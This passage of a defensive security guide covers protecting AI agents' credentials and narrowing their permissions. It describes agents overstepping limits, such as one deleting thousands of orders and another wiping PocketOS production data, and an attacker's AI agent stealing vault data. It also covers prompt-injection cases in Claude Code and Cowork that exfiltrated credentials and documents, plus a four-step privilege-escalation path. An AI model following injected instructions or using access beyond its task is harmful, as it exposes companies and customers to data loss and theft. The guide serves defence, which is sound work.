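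Even owners who notice an exposed secret often remove it but leave the key active. In November 2025 the security company Flare found 10,456 images on Docker Hub with exposed keys. Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets* reports that about a quarter of the developers removed the secret from the image within two days, but that 75% failed to cancel or replace the key. Anyone who had already downloaded the image could still use the key. Some of the images were in contractors' personal accounts, which their clients' security teams didn't monitor.

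In November 2026 Microsoft described an attack that shows how quickly a leaked secret can lead to others. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub projects and found a client secret, a password that an application uses to log in to Microsoft's cloud. The agent logged in as the application's service account and tried to read from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager. The vault rejected its first few attempts, which specified the wrong version of the API. The agent corrected the mistake and got in after roughly 28 seconds, and five minutes after its search began it was taking data.

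Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute time comes from one observed case and is not an average. Reports differ on the software used. Help Net Security's account of GitGuardian's research places the attack in a campaign that used ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes this case to agentic software in general.

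The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, but the secret may have been public for months or years before that. Its owner could have prevented the theft by revoking the secret at any point in that time. Once the agent had started, a person would have had little chance of responding, especially since a login with a valid secret looks like the application's normal activity. The secret was so valuable only because the application's account could read the vault.

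Cancelling a secret can break whatever depends on it, which is one reason teams put it off. In the shop, the accounts team's scripts use the same payment key as the agent, so cancelling the key without checking would stop those scripts too. If only employees could have seen the key, the shop can issue a new one, move each program to it and then cancel the old one. But once a secret has been public, a short outage is usually better than leaving it active while everyone updates their programs. Automatic rotation, where a service replaces secrets without waiting for a person, makes this choice easier.

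Apiiro advises owners to replace every credential the Claude Code settings file has ever held before they remove the file. A GitLab rule can then reject any push that adds the file again, but it doesn't apply to changes to a file Git already tracks, so owners have to remove existing copies first.

Reviewers also need to read the login records for the whole time the secret was exposed. GitGuardian recommends looking for new keys, new accounts and new role assignments. Cancelling the original secret would not lock out an intruder who had created one of these.

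## How a review finds excessive permissions

Once the shop has cancelled its exposed keys, its support agent still needs some working credentials. In a permissions review, reviewers work out what each credential lets the agent do and how much of that its job requires. They compare three sets of permissions:

- **Granted:** everything the account may do.
- **Used:** what the logs show the account doing over some period.
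- **Needed:** what the job requires.

An account's excessive permissions are the ones it has been granted but doesn't need. Cloud providers' tools can't identify these directly, because no log records what a job requires. They instead list the granted permissions that the account hasn't used, and this list is correct only if the account has used exactly the permissions it needs.

An agent's token can allow far more than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token, which covers every repository its owner can access. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the owner has 50 repositories, the token allows roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but summarising the open issues in one repository requires only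 two of them, both with read-only tools.

### Why an agent's logs are a poor guide

Logs are a fair guide to what an ordinary program needs, because a developer wrote each call for a reason. They are less reliable for an agent, which may use a powerful tool just because it is available.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools of each kind, and any of the six could complete the task. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower ones in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after failures. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios,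 after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may do this less often.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, reports that when a request involves several items, models tend to pick a tool that works across many resources, even though they could use a narrow one several times.

A usage report would list all these permissions as used, so a reviewer who relied on it would keep them, even though the agent might have managed without them if nobody had granted them.

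The permissions an agent needs also change from task to task. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a skill that collects details of the user's machine and sends them out in a report. This is appropriate if the user asked for it, but excessive if the user only wanted some code analyzed. A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might get, so it is usually too broad for the current one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software could work out the necessary permissions for each task, but most reviewers still have to judge a fixed role.

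### What the cloud providers' tools compare

Amazon's and Google's tools for this comparison are part of identity and access management (IAM), the system that controls accounts and permissions on a cloud platform. The table is based on AWS's documentation and Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*.

| | AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Google Cloud's IAM recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The customer chooses it, for example 90 days | At most the last 90 days |
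| Result | A list of unused roles, keys, passwords and permissions | A suggestion to remove a role or replace it with a narrower one |
| Granted access it leaves out | Access that comes from policies attached to a resource instead of the role | Roles with conditions, access control lists and Kubernetes roles |
| Use it can't see | Individual operations on data, and the passing of roles to services | Anything the account does outside Google's IAM permissions |

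Customers must create a separate analyser in AWS's IAM Access Analyzer to find unused access, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. Access Analyzer also checks for access by outsiders, so it is easy to think the unused-access check is running when it isn't. The outsider check is free, but AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* states that AWS charges for the unused-access analyser by the number of roles and users. Customers of Security Hub, which gathers security findings in one place, get a version at no extra cost. That version always looks back 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*.

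Both tools can recommend removing a permission that the agent needs but rarely uses. If customers ask about last year's orders only after Christmas, a 90-day report in November will list the agent's access to archived orders as unused. AWS records which services an account has used and keeps that record for at least 400 days, so a reviewer can check a full year. Google's recommender instead uses machine learning to predict future needs, partly from permissions that other customers' accounts often use together. This avoids some bad recommendations, but a prediction based on other accounts could also preserve a permission that the agent will never need.

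AWS records the last use of individual actions only for management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource. Reading a stored file is a data operation, so AWS's last-use report can show that the agent used the storage service but not whether it read any files. This gap is serious for an agent whose main risk is leaking customers' records, and reviewers need separate data access logs to fill it.

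Both tools can also count a permission as used when the agent has done nothing with it. AWS's record of service use includes denied attempts. On Google's cloud, a program can check which permissions on a list it has, and Google counts the check as a use of every permission on the list. A reviewer who checks the agent's account this way could make its excess permissions look necessary for the next 90 days.

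Google's recommender also skips accounts that Google manages itself unless they hold one of the three basic roles (Owner, Editor or Viewer). The default account on Vertex AI has a different role, so if an agent uses it, the recommender would not suggest removing the agent's access to the project's files.

### The support agent's permissions

The recommender would probably flag the shop's cloud key, because Editor is one of the basic roles. In an example on Google Cloud's blog, that role has more than two thousand permissions. But by default the recommender needs 90 days of data first, and it can't assess the database password or the payment key, because the database and the payment company control those credentials' permissions.

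Reviewers therefore have to make their own list that covers all the credentials. The agent is allowed to do everything in the table below. Suppose the logs cover the last 90 days, including the day the agent deleted thousands of orders while trying to remove a duplicate.

| Action and resource | Credential | Used? | Needed? | Decision based on use alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send text to the model | Model key | Yes | Yes | Keep |
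| Read current orders | Database password | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Save draft refunds | Database password | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Read last year's orders | Database password | No | Yes, after Christmas | Remove, wrongly |
| Delete orders | Database password | Yes | No | Keep, wrongly |
| Issue refunds | Payment key | No | No | Remove |
| Save attachments in one folder | Cloud key | Yes | Yes | Keep |
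| Delete other files in the project | Cloud key | No | No | Remove |
| Create virtual machines | Cloud key | No | No | Remove |
| Act as other service accounts | Cloud key | No | No | Remove |

Relying on the logs gave the right answer in eight of the ten rows. Of the two mistakes, one would stop the agent from answering customers in January, and the other would leave it able to delete the orders again. Only someone who knows what the agent is for can correct them.

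Reviewers should also note how much of a resource each task needs. Even "Read current orders" is too broad for a reply to one customer.

### Effective permissions and indirect paths

An account can often do more than its own roles suggest. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

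Some of this authority is inherited. On Google's cloud, a role granted on a folder or an organisation also applies to the projects inside it, and a role granted to a group applies to every member. A reviewer who looks only at the roles granted to the agent by name in one project could miss both.

The agent may also be able to take on another identity or change its own role. In the shop's case, the Editor role doesn't include permission to change who has which role in the project, so it seems that the agent can't make itself an administrator. But suppose the project also has a deployment account, which the developers allowed to change permissions so that it could set up new services. An attacker who controls the agent could then do the following:

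1. Use the agent's cloud key to create a virtual machine, which Editor allows.
2. Attach the deployment account to the machine, because Editor also lets its holder act as the project's other service accounts.
3. Run a program on the machine that requests the deployment account's credential from the metadata service.
4. Use that credential to give the agent's account the Owner role, which has full control of the project.

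None of the permissions on this path is administrator-level, and each account looks reasonable on its own. The shop could close the path by stopping the deployment account from changing permissions. Stopping the agent from acting as other accounts would be better, because that also closes similar paths through any powerful account the shop adds later.

Reviewers can look for these paths by starting with the agent's account and listing every identity it can act as, every role it can edit, every machine it can run code on and every stored secret it can read. They add the permissions each of these provides, then repeat the search from the new identities until they find nothing more. On a large platform this requires software, but for a small project a person can do it with a diagram.

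The providers' tools help only partly with indirect paths. Google Cloud lists six permissions that let one account impersonate another, and its recommender reports service accounts that can use them in a project other than their own. The shop's path stays within one project, so it would not appear in that report. Google rates all these reports as low severity and doesn't base recommendations on them alone, since removing a permission in active use could break something. On AWS, the equivalent of the second step usually requires a permission called iam:PassRole, which is missing from the record of used actions, so a reviewer has to look for it in the role's policy.

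### Questions to ask before deployment

A new agent has no history of use, so a usage tool can't assess it before release. A design review can, and it is also cheaper to narrow a role before other programs depend on it. For each credential, the reviewers ask:

- Which tasks need it, and which actions on which resources do those tasks require?
- What is the most damage somebody could do with it, including through other accounts?
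- Whose text will the agent read while it has access to this credential?
- Which other people and programs use it?
- Who is responsible for it, and when does it expire?
- How would the company cancel it, and what would stop working?

The shop's payment key fails at the first question, since no task needs it, and the administrator's database password fails at the second.

Reviewers should ask these questions again whenever someone replaces the credential. DZone's *OWASP Top Non-Human Identity Risks* notes that the developer who replaces a secret has to decide how much access to grant, just as the developer who created it did.

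Some answers should stop a release until somebody fixes the problem. Most of them correspond to entries in the Non-Human Identities Top 10 for 2025, a ranking by the security community OWASP of risks involving service accounts, API keys and other software identities (NHIs). The entries below use the numbers and English titles in *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation.

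| Reason to stop the release | Example | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcards in a role's actions or resources | The AgentCore toolkit's role covered every agent's memories | NHI5:2025 Overprivileged NHI |
| Several programs share the account | The accounts team's scripts use the agent's payment key | NHI9:2025 NHI Reuse |
| One key covers staging and production | An agent working in staging deleted PocketOS's production data | NHI8:2025 Environment Isolation |
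| One key can delete production data and its backups | The shop's cloud key covers the whole project | NHI5:2025 Overprivileged NHI |
| Nobody owns the account | A contractor created it and has since left | NHI1:2025 Improper Offboarding |
| The credential never expires | A developer pasted in a permanent cloud key | NHI7:2025 Long-Lived Secrets |

The OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 has no separate entry for backups, but hardly any agent needs permission to delete both a company's data and its backups. The list's second entry, NHI2:2025 Secret Leakage, covers the exposed keys that a secrets review looks for.

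These problems often occur together. Help Net Security reports that Hush Security found 24% of the hardcoded secrets in its study were of types that, by design, have broad access and never expire. In a 2026 survey, 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*.

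OWASP's ranking shouldn't decide which problem a company fixes first, because a low-ranked problem can still be the most dangerous one for a particular agent. Skverer (2025) explains in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that experts from five security companies ranked the risks by how easily attackers can exploit them, how much damage they can do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. The experts used breach data, industry reports and their own experience.

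### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) and ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) are especially relevant to a permissions review. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), written by a co-lead of the list, explains both with examples.

ASI02 covers cases where an agent does harm with tools it is supposed to have. For example, an attacker persuades an agent to treat valid records as old ones and delete them, and the agent then emails out the deleted data. The agent has permission to take each of these steps. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking whether the agent needs to delete records at all, but a company may decide that it does.

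ASI03 covers agents that end up with authority nobody meant them to have, such as through a stored credential or an inherited role. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding agent holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent when work passes between them. An attacker then gets the second agent to make a private repository public. A reviewer who looked at each agent's assigned permissions would have found nothing wrong with the second agent. The PocketOS deletion also fits this entry because it involved a stored credential, as does the Kiro outage, which involved an inherited role.

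The two OWASP lists are useful together because the 2025 list describes faults in an account and the agentic list describes how an agent can do damage through them.

### Testing that the platform refuses

A role can look narrow and still allow too much, so reviewers should also test it. They try each action marked as unneeded on a harmless target, such as a spare file or a made-up order, using the agent's own credentials in the environment where the agent will run. They should send the requests directly rather than through the model, because the model might refuse an action that the account allows.

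The reviewers then have to check why each request failed. A test that counted any error as a refusal would have passed the account in Microsoft's Key Vault case, where the first requests failed only because of a wrong API version. Row-level security raises no error when the agent tries to read forbidden rows, so an empty result might mean that the policy works or that the table is empty. To tell the difference, the reviewers can add a ticket for an invented customer and check that the agent's login can't see it.

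For the shop, the most important test is trying to attach the deployment account to a new virtual machine. If Google blocks the attempt, the second step toward administrator rights is no longer possible. The reviewers should also confirm that every needed action still works, including access to last year's orders, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes a role.

### How common excessive permissions are

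There is little measured evidence on agents' accounts. Most recent figures come from surveys by companies that sell access controls, and these surveys record what security staff believe about their agents.

The survey answers also suggest that people's beliefs about their agents' access are unreliable. In research by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates, only 33% of agents had least-privilege access, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary (Alger, 2026, *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*).

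Teleport (2026) interviewed 205 security leaders and reported 4.5 times more security incidents at companies with over-privileged AI systems. Datacentre Solutions' *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* gives the underlying rates as 76% and 17%. Broad permissions probably make incidents worse, but this comparison can't show by how much. A company that has had an incident is more likely to have examined its permissions and found them excessive, and companies that restrict access carefully probably take other precautions too.

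Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* comes closer to measuring actual accounts. It reports that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services can take on roles with critical or high excess permissions. This figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show what share of agents have such a role or whether any agent uses one. In the same research, Tenable found that 49% of identities with critical excess permissions were dormant. Usage tools are good at finding dormant identities because none of their permissions are being used.

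Larger studies have measured permissions in older kinds of software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed, and a 2023 analysis by Microsoft in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. The second figure measures unused permissions, which are not necessarily excessive. Neither study was about agents, but agents often get their access through the same cloud accounts and tokens.

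### Whether AI reviewers can find the excess

An AI model could do much of this work by comparing a role's policy with a description of the agent's job. There is even less evidence on how well models do this, and the closest studies test related skills.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a strict test of whether a model understands a policy. The model explains one of 587 AWS policies in plain language, then rebuilds the policy in a fresh session from the explanation alone. A separate program checks whether the original and the copy allow exactly the same requests. This is a good way to catch explanations that are fluent but wrong. However, even passing every time would show only that the model can work out what a policy grants, and a reviewer must also know what the agent needs.

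Writing a policy is harder. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) left the consistent production of correct policies to future work.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' permission decisions with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident, and 66.9% when it had no record of the user's earlier decisions. But the study found that users grant agents too much access, so a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would approve the same excessive access.

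A company that wants to use an AI reviewer can test it on a copy of its own setup. The company adds unneeded permissions, including an indirect path like the one through the deployment account, and counts how many the reviewer finds. It should also count how many needed permissions the reviewer flags, because a reviewer that flagged everything would find all the added ones.

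## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Even after thorough reviews, the shop's support agent still needs credentials for its model, database and file storage. The shop can choose where to keep those credentials, how long they work, and whether the agent ever holds them. A company can combine the remedies below, which start with the one that removes the fewest opportunities for theft.

### A secrets manager instead of a .env file

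An administrator stores the database password once in a secrets manager and decides which accounts may read it. When the agent program starts, it logs in to the manager and requests the password by name. The manager checks the account's permissions, logs the request and returns the password.

The shop can then delete the .env files from its laptops, servers and backups. But many programs expect the password in an environment variable, so developers often fetch it into one with a startup script like the one Oliveira and Fiser recommend. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret injected this way is still exposed to code the agent generates. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, encrypts users' secrets in storage but receives them as environment variables, and its manual page *Environment Variables* warns that the agent may leak them through code changes, logs or outside requests.

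The main objection to secrets managers is that a password can still be stolen after the program fetches it. The LiteLLM malware would have collected a fetched password as easily as one from a .env file. The program also needs a credential to log in to the manager, and a thief who finds it can fetch the others. In the attack Microsoft described, the leaked client secret gave access to the company's Key Vault in this way.

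The objection is correct about the running agent, but a manager still improves other things.

| | .env file | Manager, then an environment variable |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the secret from the running agent | The agent program, its libraries and the commands it launches | The same |
| Who can read the stored copy | Anyone with the file, a backup of it or an image that contains it | Accounts with permission, and the manager's administrators |
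| Record of access | Usually none | Each release of the secret, but not what the program does with it |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until the owner cancels it | The same, unless the manager also replaces it on a schedule |
| Work needed to replace it | Find and edit every copy | Change it once and restart the programs that use it |

To shorten the life of a stolen copy, the company has to change the credential itself.

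### Credentials that expire

Some secrets managers can create a credential on demand. For the shop's database, this would work as follows:

1. The agent program asks the manager for access to the orders database.
2. The manager logs in to the database with its own account and creates a new user with a random password and a fixed set of permissions.
3. It gives the program the username and password, which work for one hour.
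4. When the hour is up, the manager deletes the user. A program that still needs access has to ask again.

A password that turns up in an old log or transcript is then useless. Each session also has its own username, so the database's records can show which session deleted an order. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, cancels these temporary credentials if an agent launched through its proxy tool exits before they expire.

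The credential's short life doesn't protect the database during that hour, and it doesn't protect against malware that stays on the machine. The manager also needs a database account that can create users, which is more powerful than any credential the agent had.

Many services issue only fixed keys. For these, a company can use rotation, which means replacing the key at regular intervals. How much this helps depends on how quickly thieves act. Suppose a company replaces a key every R days, a theft is equally likely at any point in that cycle, and heavy use begins d days after the theft. If d is smaller than R, the chance that the key stops working before heavy use begins is d/R. Wiz saw a gap of about four days for one of the two keys it tracked:

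- Replacing the key every 90 days gives a chance of 4/90, or about 4%.
- Every 30 days gives 4/30, or about 13%.
- Every 7 days gives 4/7, or about 57%.
- With daily replacement, the key would always expire in time.

If most keys lasted only a day, thieves would probably use them sooner. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* cites an FBI alert about ARTEX intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Scheduled rotation is therefore no substitute for cancelling a key as soon as someone discovers a leak.

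Environment variables make rotation harder, because a running process doesn't pick up later changes to the stored value. Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, the manual page for Claude Code's cloud sessions, explains that after a user edits a variable, an existing session keeps the old value until Anthropic restores or rebuilds its virtual machine. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which the agent holds only a placeholder and the real key stays in a vault. When the owner changes that key, running sessions use the new one on their next call.

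### Workload identity and the first credential

An agent doesn't need a stored password for the secrets manager if the platform it runs on can confirm its identity. On Google's and Amazon's clouds, the agent can log in to the manager with temporary credentials from the metadata service, or use those credentials directly with the cloud's own services. For example, an agent that calls its models through Amazon's Bedrock can use the machine's role instead of a model key.

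Companies whose programs run in several places can use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity. It gives each program a name that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://shop.example/support-agent. In SPIRE, the best-known software for the standard, a program gets its identity like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule, such as "a process running under this user, from this container image, is the support agent".
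2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
3. The support agent connects to the helper without presenting any password. The helper asks the operating system which process has connected and compares the answer with the rules.
4. If a rule matches, the helper gives the agent a certificate bearing its name. By default it lasts an hour, and the helper supplies a new one before it expires.

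The agent can then show this certificate to the secrets manager, or to any other service that accepts it.

Cloud identity federation extends the idea across companies, using the kind of exchange that Railway's deployment pipeline relied on. Suppose the shop's agent runs at a hosting company but saves attachments on Google's cloud. The agent can trade a signed statement from the hosting company for a temporary Google credential. The shop then doesn't have to store a Google key at the hosting company, where an intruder could decrypt it. But the shop has to write the rule for which programs qualify. If the rule accepts any program from that hosting company, another customer's program could log in as the shop's.

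Workload identity solves the first-credential problem when an attacker steals files or copies a database, because there is no stored key to find. It is less effective against code already running beside the agent. A shell command the agent launches usually runs as the same user and in the same container as the agent, so a SPIFFE helper may give it the agent's certificate, just as the metadata service gives any program on the machine the role's credentials. To prevent this, the operator has to run the agent's commands in a sandbox that can't reach the helper or the metadata service.

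### Tracing a request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy removes the secret from the agent's environment altogether. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolation on a developer's computer. Take a request from the agent to its model:

1. The developer stores the model key on the computer, outside the sandbox, usually in the operating system's encrypted keychain. Inside the sandbox, the agent sees only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".
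2. The agent program prepares an ordinary request to the model company, with the placeholder where the key should be.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, intercepts the request and checks whether its destination matches a service that has a stored key.
4. If it does, the proxy looks up the key and writes it into the request, replacing the placeholder.
5. The proxy sends the request on to the model company, which sees a normal login.
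6. The response comes back through the proxy to the agent.

If a customer persuades the agent to print its environment variables, the reply contains the placeholder "proxy-managed" instead of the real key. Malware in one of the agent's libraries would collect the same placeholder. If the agent sends the placeholder to a stranger's website, the proxy doesn't add a key because it has none for that address.

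A key can still come back in the response, for example in an error message that repeats the request. For some secrets, Docker's proxy searches responses for the key and several encoded forms of it, and masks any matches. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, since a service could split the key between two fields.

The proxy has to decrypt each encrypted web request, change it and encrypt it again. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that the operator must therefore install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment, so programs there accept the proxy in place of the real website. It also suggests a simpler design for some services, in which the whole tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent sends the tool a request, and the tool logs in to the service and returns the result. This design suits the shop's database, because a proxy that only edits web requests can't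 insert a password into a database connection.

### An experiment with a vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a credential proxy in their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each secret with the address of its service in a record called a connector. An agent's code receives the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the secret to requests for that address. The researchers assumed that an attacker could control the agent's instructions and asked what the agent's code could then reach.

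On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the secure outcome for each probe in advance.

| What the code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub without supplying a key | GitHub accepted the call and identified the account |
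| Search 20 environment variables and the process's environment file | No match for a secret |
| Look in 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Request cloud credentials from Amazon's and Google's metadata services | No answer within six seconds |
| Call three websites that repeat whatever they receive | No login details in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API, which had no connector | OpenAI rejected the call because it had no key |

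All 16 probes had the secure outcome. The successful GitHub call shows that the vault could log in for the code while the code's own request contained no key. This call is important because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other checks.

The searches for leaked secrets are weaker evidence. The researchers never planted a key in the environment to test whether their search would find it. They searched for suspicious variable names and the prefixes of common token formats, but FRED's keys are plain strings of letters and digits without a distinctive prefix. Even the most thorough search, in the FRED experiment, could therefore have missed a FRED key stored under an ordinary name. The researchers also scanned the environment in the GitHub experiment, where a token's format is easier to recognise.

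The FRED connector also failed to log in, because the vault put the key in a request header and FRED expects it in the web address. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work, and a developer in a hurry might fix this by putting the key back in an environment variable.

The researchers used their own judgement, not measurements, to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15. The experiments showed that the basic mechanism worked in one product, with one service, on one day. They left out some likely attacks, such as a website that redirects an authenticated request to another address.

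### Claude Code and Codex in the cloud

Anthropic and OpenAI both run coding agents on their own cloud machines but handle users' secrets differently. Claude Code's current protection is recent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still said that cloud environments had no dedicated secrets store and told users not to add API keys as environment variables, because anyone who used the environment could read them.

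By November, users could add "network secrets". Anthropic explains that a proxy adds the secret to requests for the websites the user lists, after each request has left the session's virtual machine. For GitHub, the machine holds a limited session credential, which a separate proxy exchanges for the user's real token. Any command Claude runs can still read ordinary environment variables, so users have to enter secrets in the right field on the settings page. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* states that environments that customers host themselves don't have network secrets.

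According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, as of June 2026, Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. A setup script can use them first, for example to download a private software package. Environment variables, however, remain for the whole task. The agent has no internet access by default.

This gives the agent no way to use a secret while it works, which is safer than a proxy but rules out some jobs. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user whose agent needed API keys considered having the setup script copy them back into the environment, but recognised that this would be equivalent to storing them as ordinary variables. A setup script that writes a key to a file could accidentally expose it to the agent too. A proxy is the better choice for an agent that has to call an outside service repeatedly.

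Other companies have adopted the proxy design. Cloudflare (2026) added credential injection to its sandboxes in April, so code inside them can call a service such as GitHub without access to the key.

### Using a key without seeing it

A proxy protects the secret, but an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can still misuse the access the proxy provides. The attacker cannot copy the secret and use it elsewhere, so the misuse has to go through the agent and stops when the operator shuts the agent down.

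A proxy can also refuse some requests. Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks API requests for repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session, and rejects attempts to delete a branch. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can change, so users have to set that limit on GitHub.

Shared environments need particular care because a network secret works in every session in its environment, no matter who started the session. If one employee adds a key for the company's billing service to a shared environment, a colleague who has never had a key could use it through Claude.

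### Restricting outgoing connections

Operators can also limit where the agent sends data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt told Claude Code to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences against hostile text had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer, and blocking access to the file would have kept the credentials out of the request.

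An agent restricted to a list of permitted websites can still leak data through those sites. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's own API. Someone outside the company reported that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key could get the agent to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Operators have to consider everything an agent could do on each permitted website, including sending data to someone else's account.

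Adding a secret can also expand the set of websites an agent can reach. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, an agent can generally reach any website listed for a network secret, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block it. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, an owner can restrict a secret to particular websites or leave it unrestricted, in which case, Anthropic notes, the network settings are the only limit on where the secret can go. An agent with open internet access could then send the real key to an attacker's website by making a request there.

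### Separate keys and spending caps

If each agent has its own model key, the owner can see which agent is responsible for a sudden rise in use and cancel its key without stopping the others. The shop's accounts team and its support agent share a payment key, so the shop can do neither. Separate keys don't prevent theft, and an intruder who reaches the store that holds them, as at Railway, can take them all.

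A spending cap limits the bill even when nobody notices the theft. METR's thief used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day. If the shop's agent normally costs $40 a day and the shop caps its key at $100 a day, three weeks of theft could cost at most $2,100, including the agent's own use. The cap has to stop requests, because a budget that only sends an email lets the spending continue until somebody reads it.

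METR could not cap usage of its donated key. A proxy that held the key could have counted requests and blocked any over a set limit, as long as the agent never had the real key to give away.

If a thief reaches the daily cap, the agent stops answering customers. An alert well below the cap, at $60 for instance, gives the shop a chance to act before that happens. A cap also does little to protect data, because an attacker could read thousands of customers' records for a few dollars.

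### What these remedies cost

Each remedy adds work between the agent and the service. A proxy on the same computer probably adds little delay next to the seconds a model can take to answer, but fetching the key from a secrets manager on every request adds another network call. Docker's proxy avoids this by caching most fetched keys for 55 minutes, so it could keep sending an old key for most of an hour after the owner replaced it in the manager. Users can shorten that period or turn caching off.

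Some programs also ignore the settings that direct traffic through a proxy. Anthropic cites a standard function in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, that needs an extra setting to use the proxy. If the sandbox blocks all other routes, such a program fails, which is safe but takes time to diagnose.

A more serious drawback is that the proxy or manager becomes a central target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 it disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for its users' applications. Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM as a possible proxy, and the March attack would have exposed every key held by an infected gateway. Anthropic also found that its custom proxy failed while the widely used isolation software around it did not. A small company is therefore probably safer with an established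 proxy, kept on a separate machine with fixed package versions, than with one it writes itself.

Finally, both methods depend on which credentials the service accepts. Workload identity works only with services that support it, which rules out a payment company that issues only fixed keys. A proxy can hold a fixed key, but it has to supply the key in the form each service requires, as the FRED test showed.

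For the shop, this leads to a different choice for each of its four secrets:

| Secret | Where it should go | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | In a proxy outside the sandbox, with a daily cap | Waste money up to the cap |
| Database password | In a query tool outside the sandbox, which requests a new password every hour | Run any query the database account allows |
| Payment key | Nowhere near the agent, which only drafts refunds | Draft a wrong refund, which an employee can reject |
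| Cloud key | Replaced by a workload identity for an upload tool outside the sandbox | Anything the upload tool offers |

With these changes, the customer who asked for the environment variables would receive nothing usable. But the report of a duplicate order could still cause the shop to lose thousands of orders, because the new hourly password would carry the same administrator rights as the old one unless the shop also restricted the account's permissions.

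## Narrowing what the agent's account can do

To stop the agent from deleting orders, the shop has to replace the database administrator account with one that can do little more than look up orders and save draft refunds. It also has to decide how much of that access each conversation needs, and who will carry out the few destructive actions the business requires.

### One identity for each agent

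An agent needs its own account before anyone can narrow its permissions, since a shared account has to cover every program that uses it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that sharing credentials makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the records can't show which of them acted.

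The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials limited to its task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's August 2026 advice counts API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's possible blast radius. The PocketOS token would have counted too, although nobody had assigned it to the agent.

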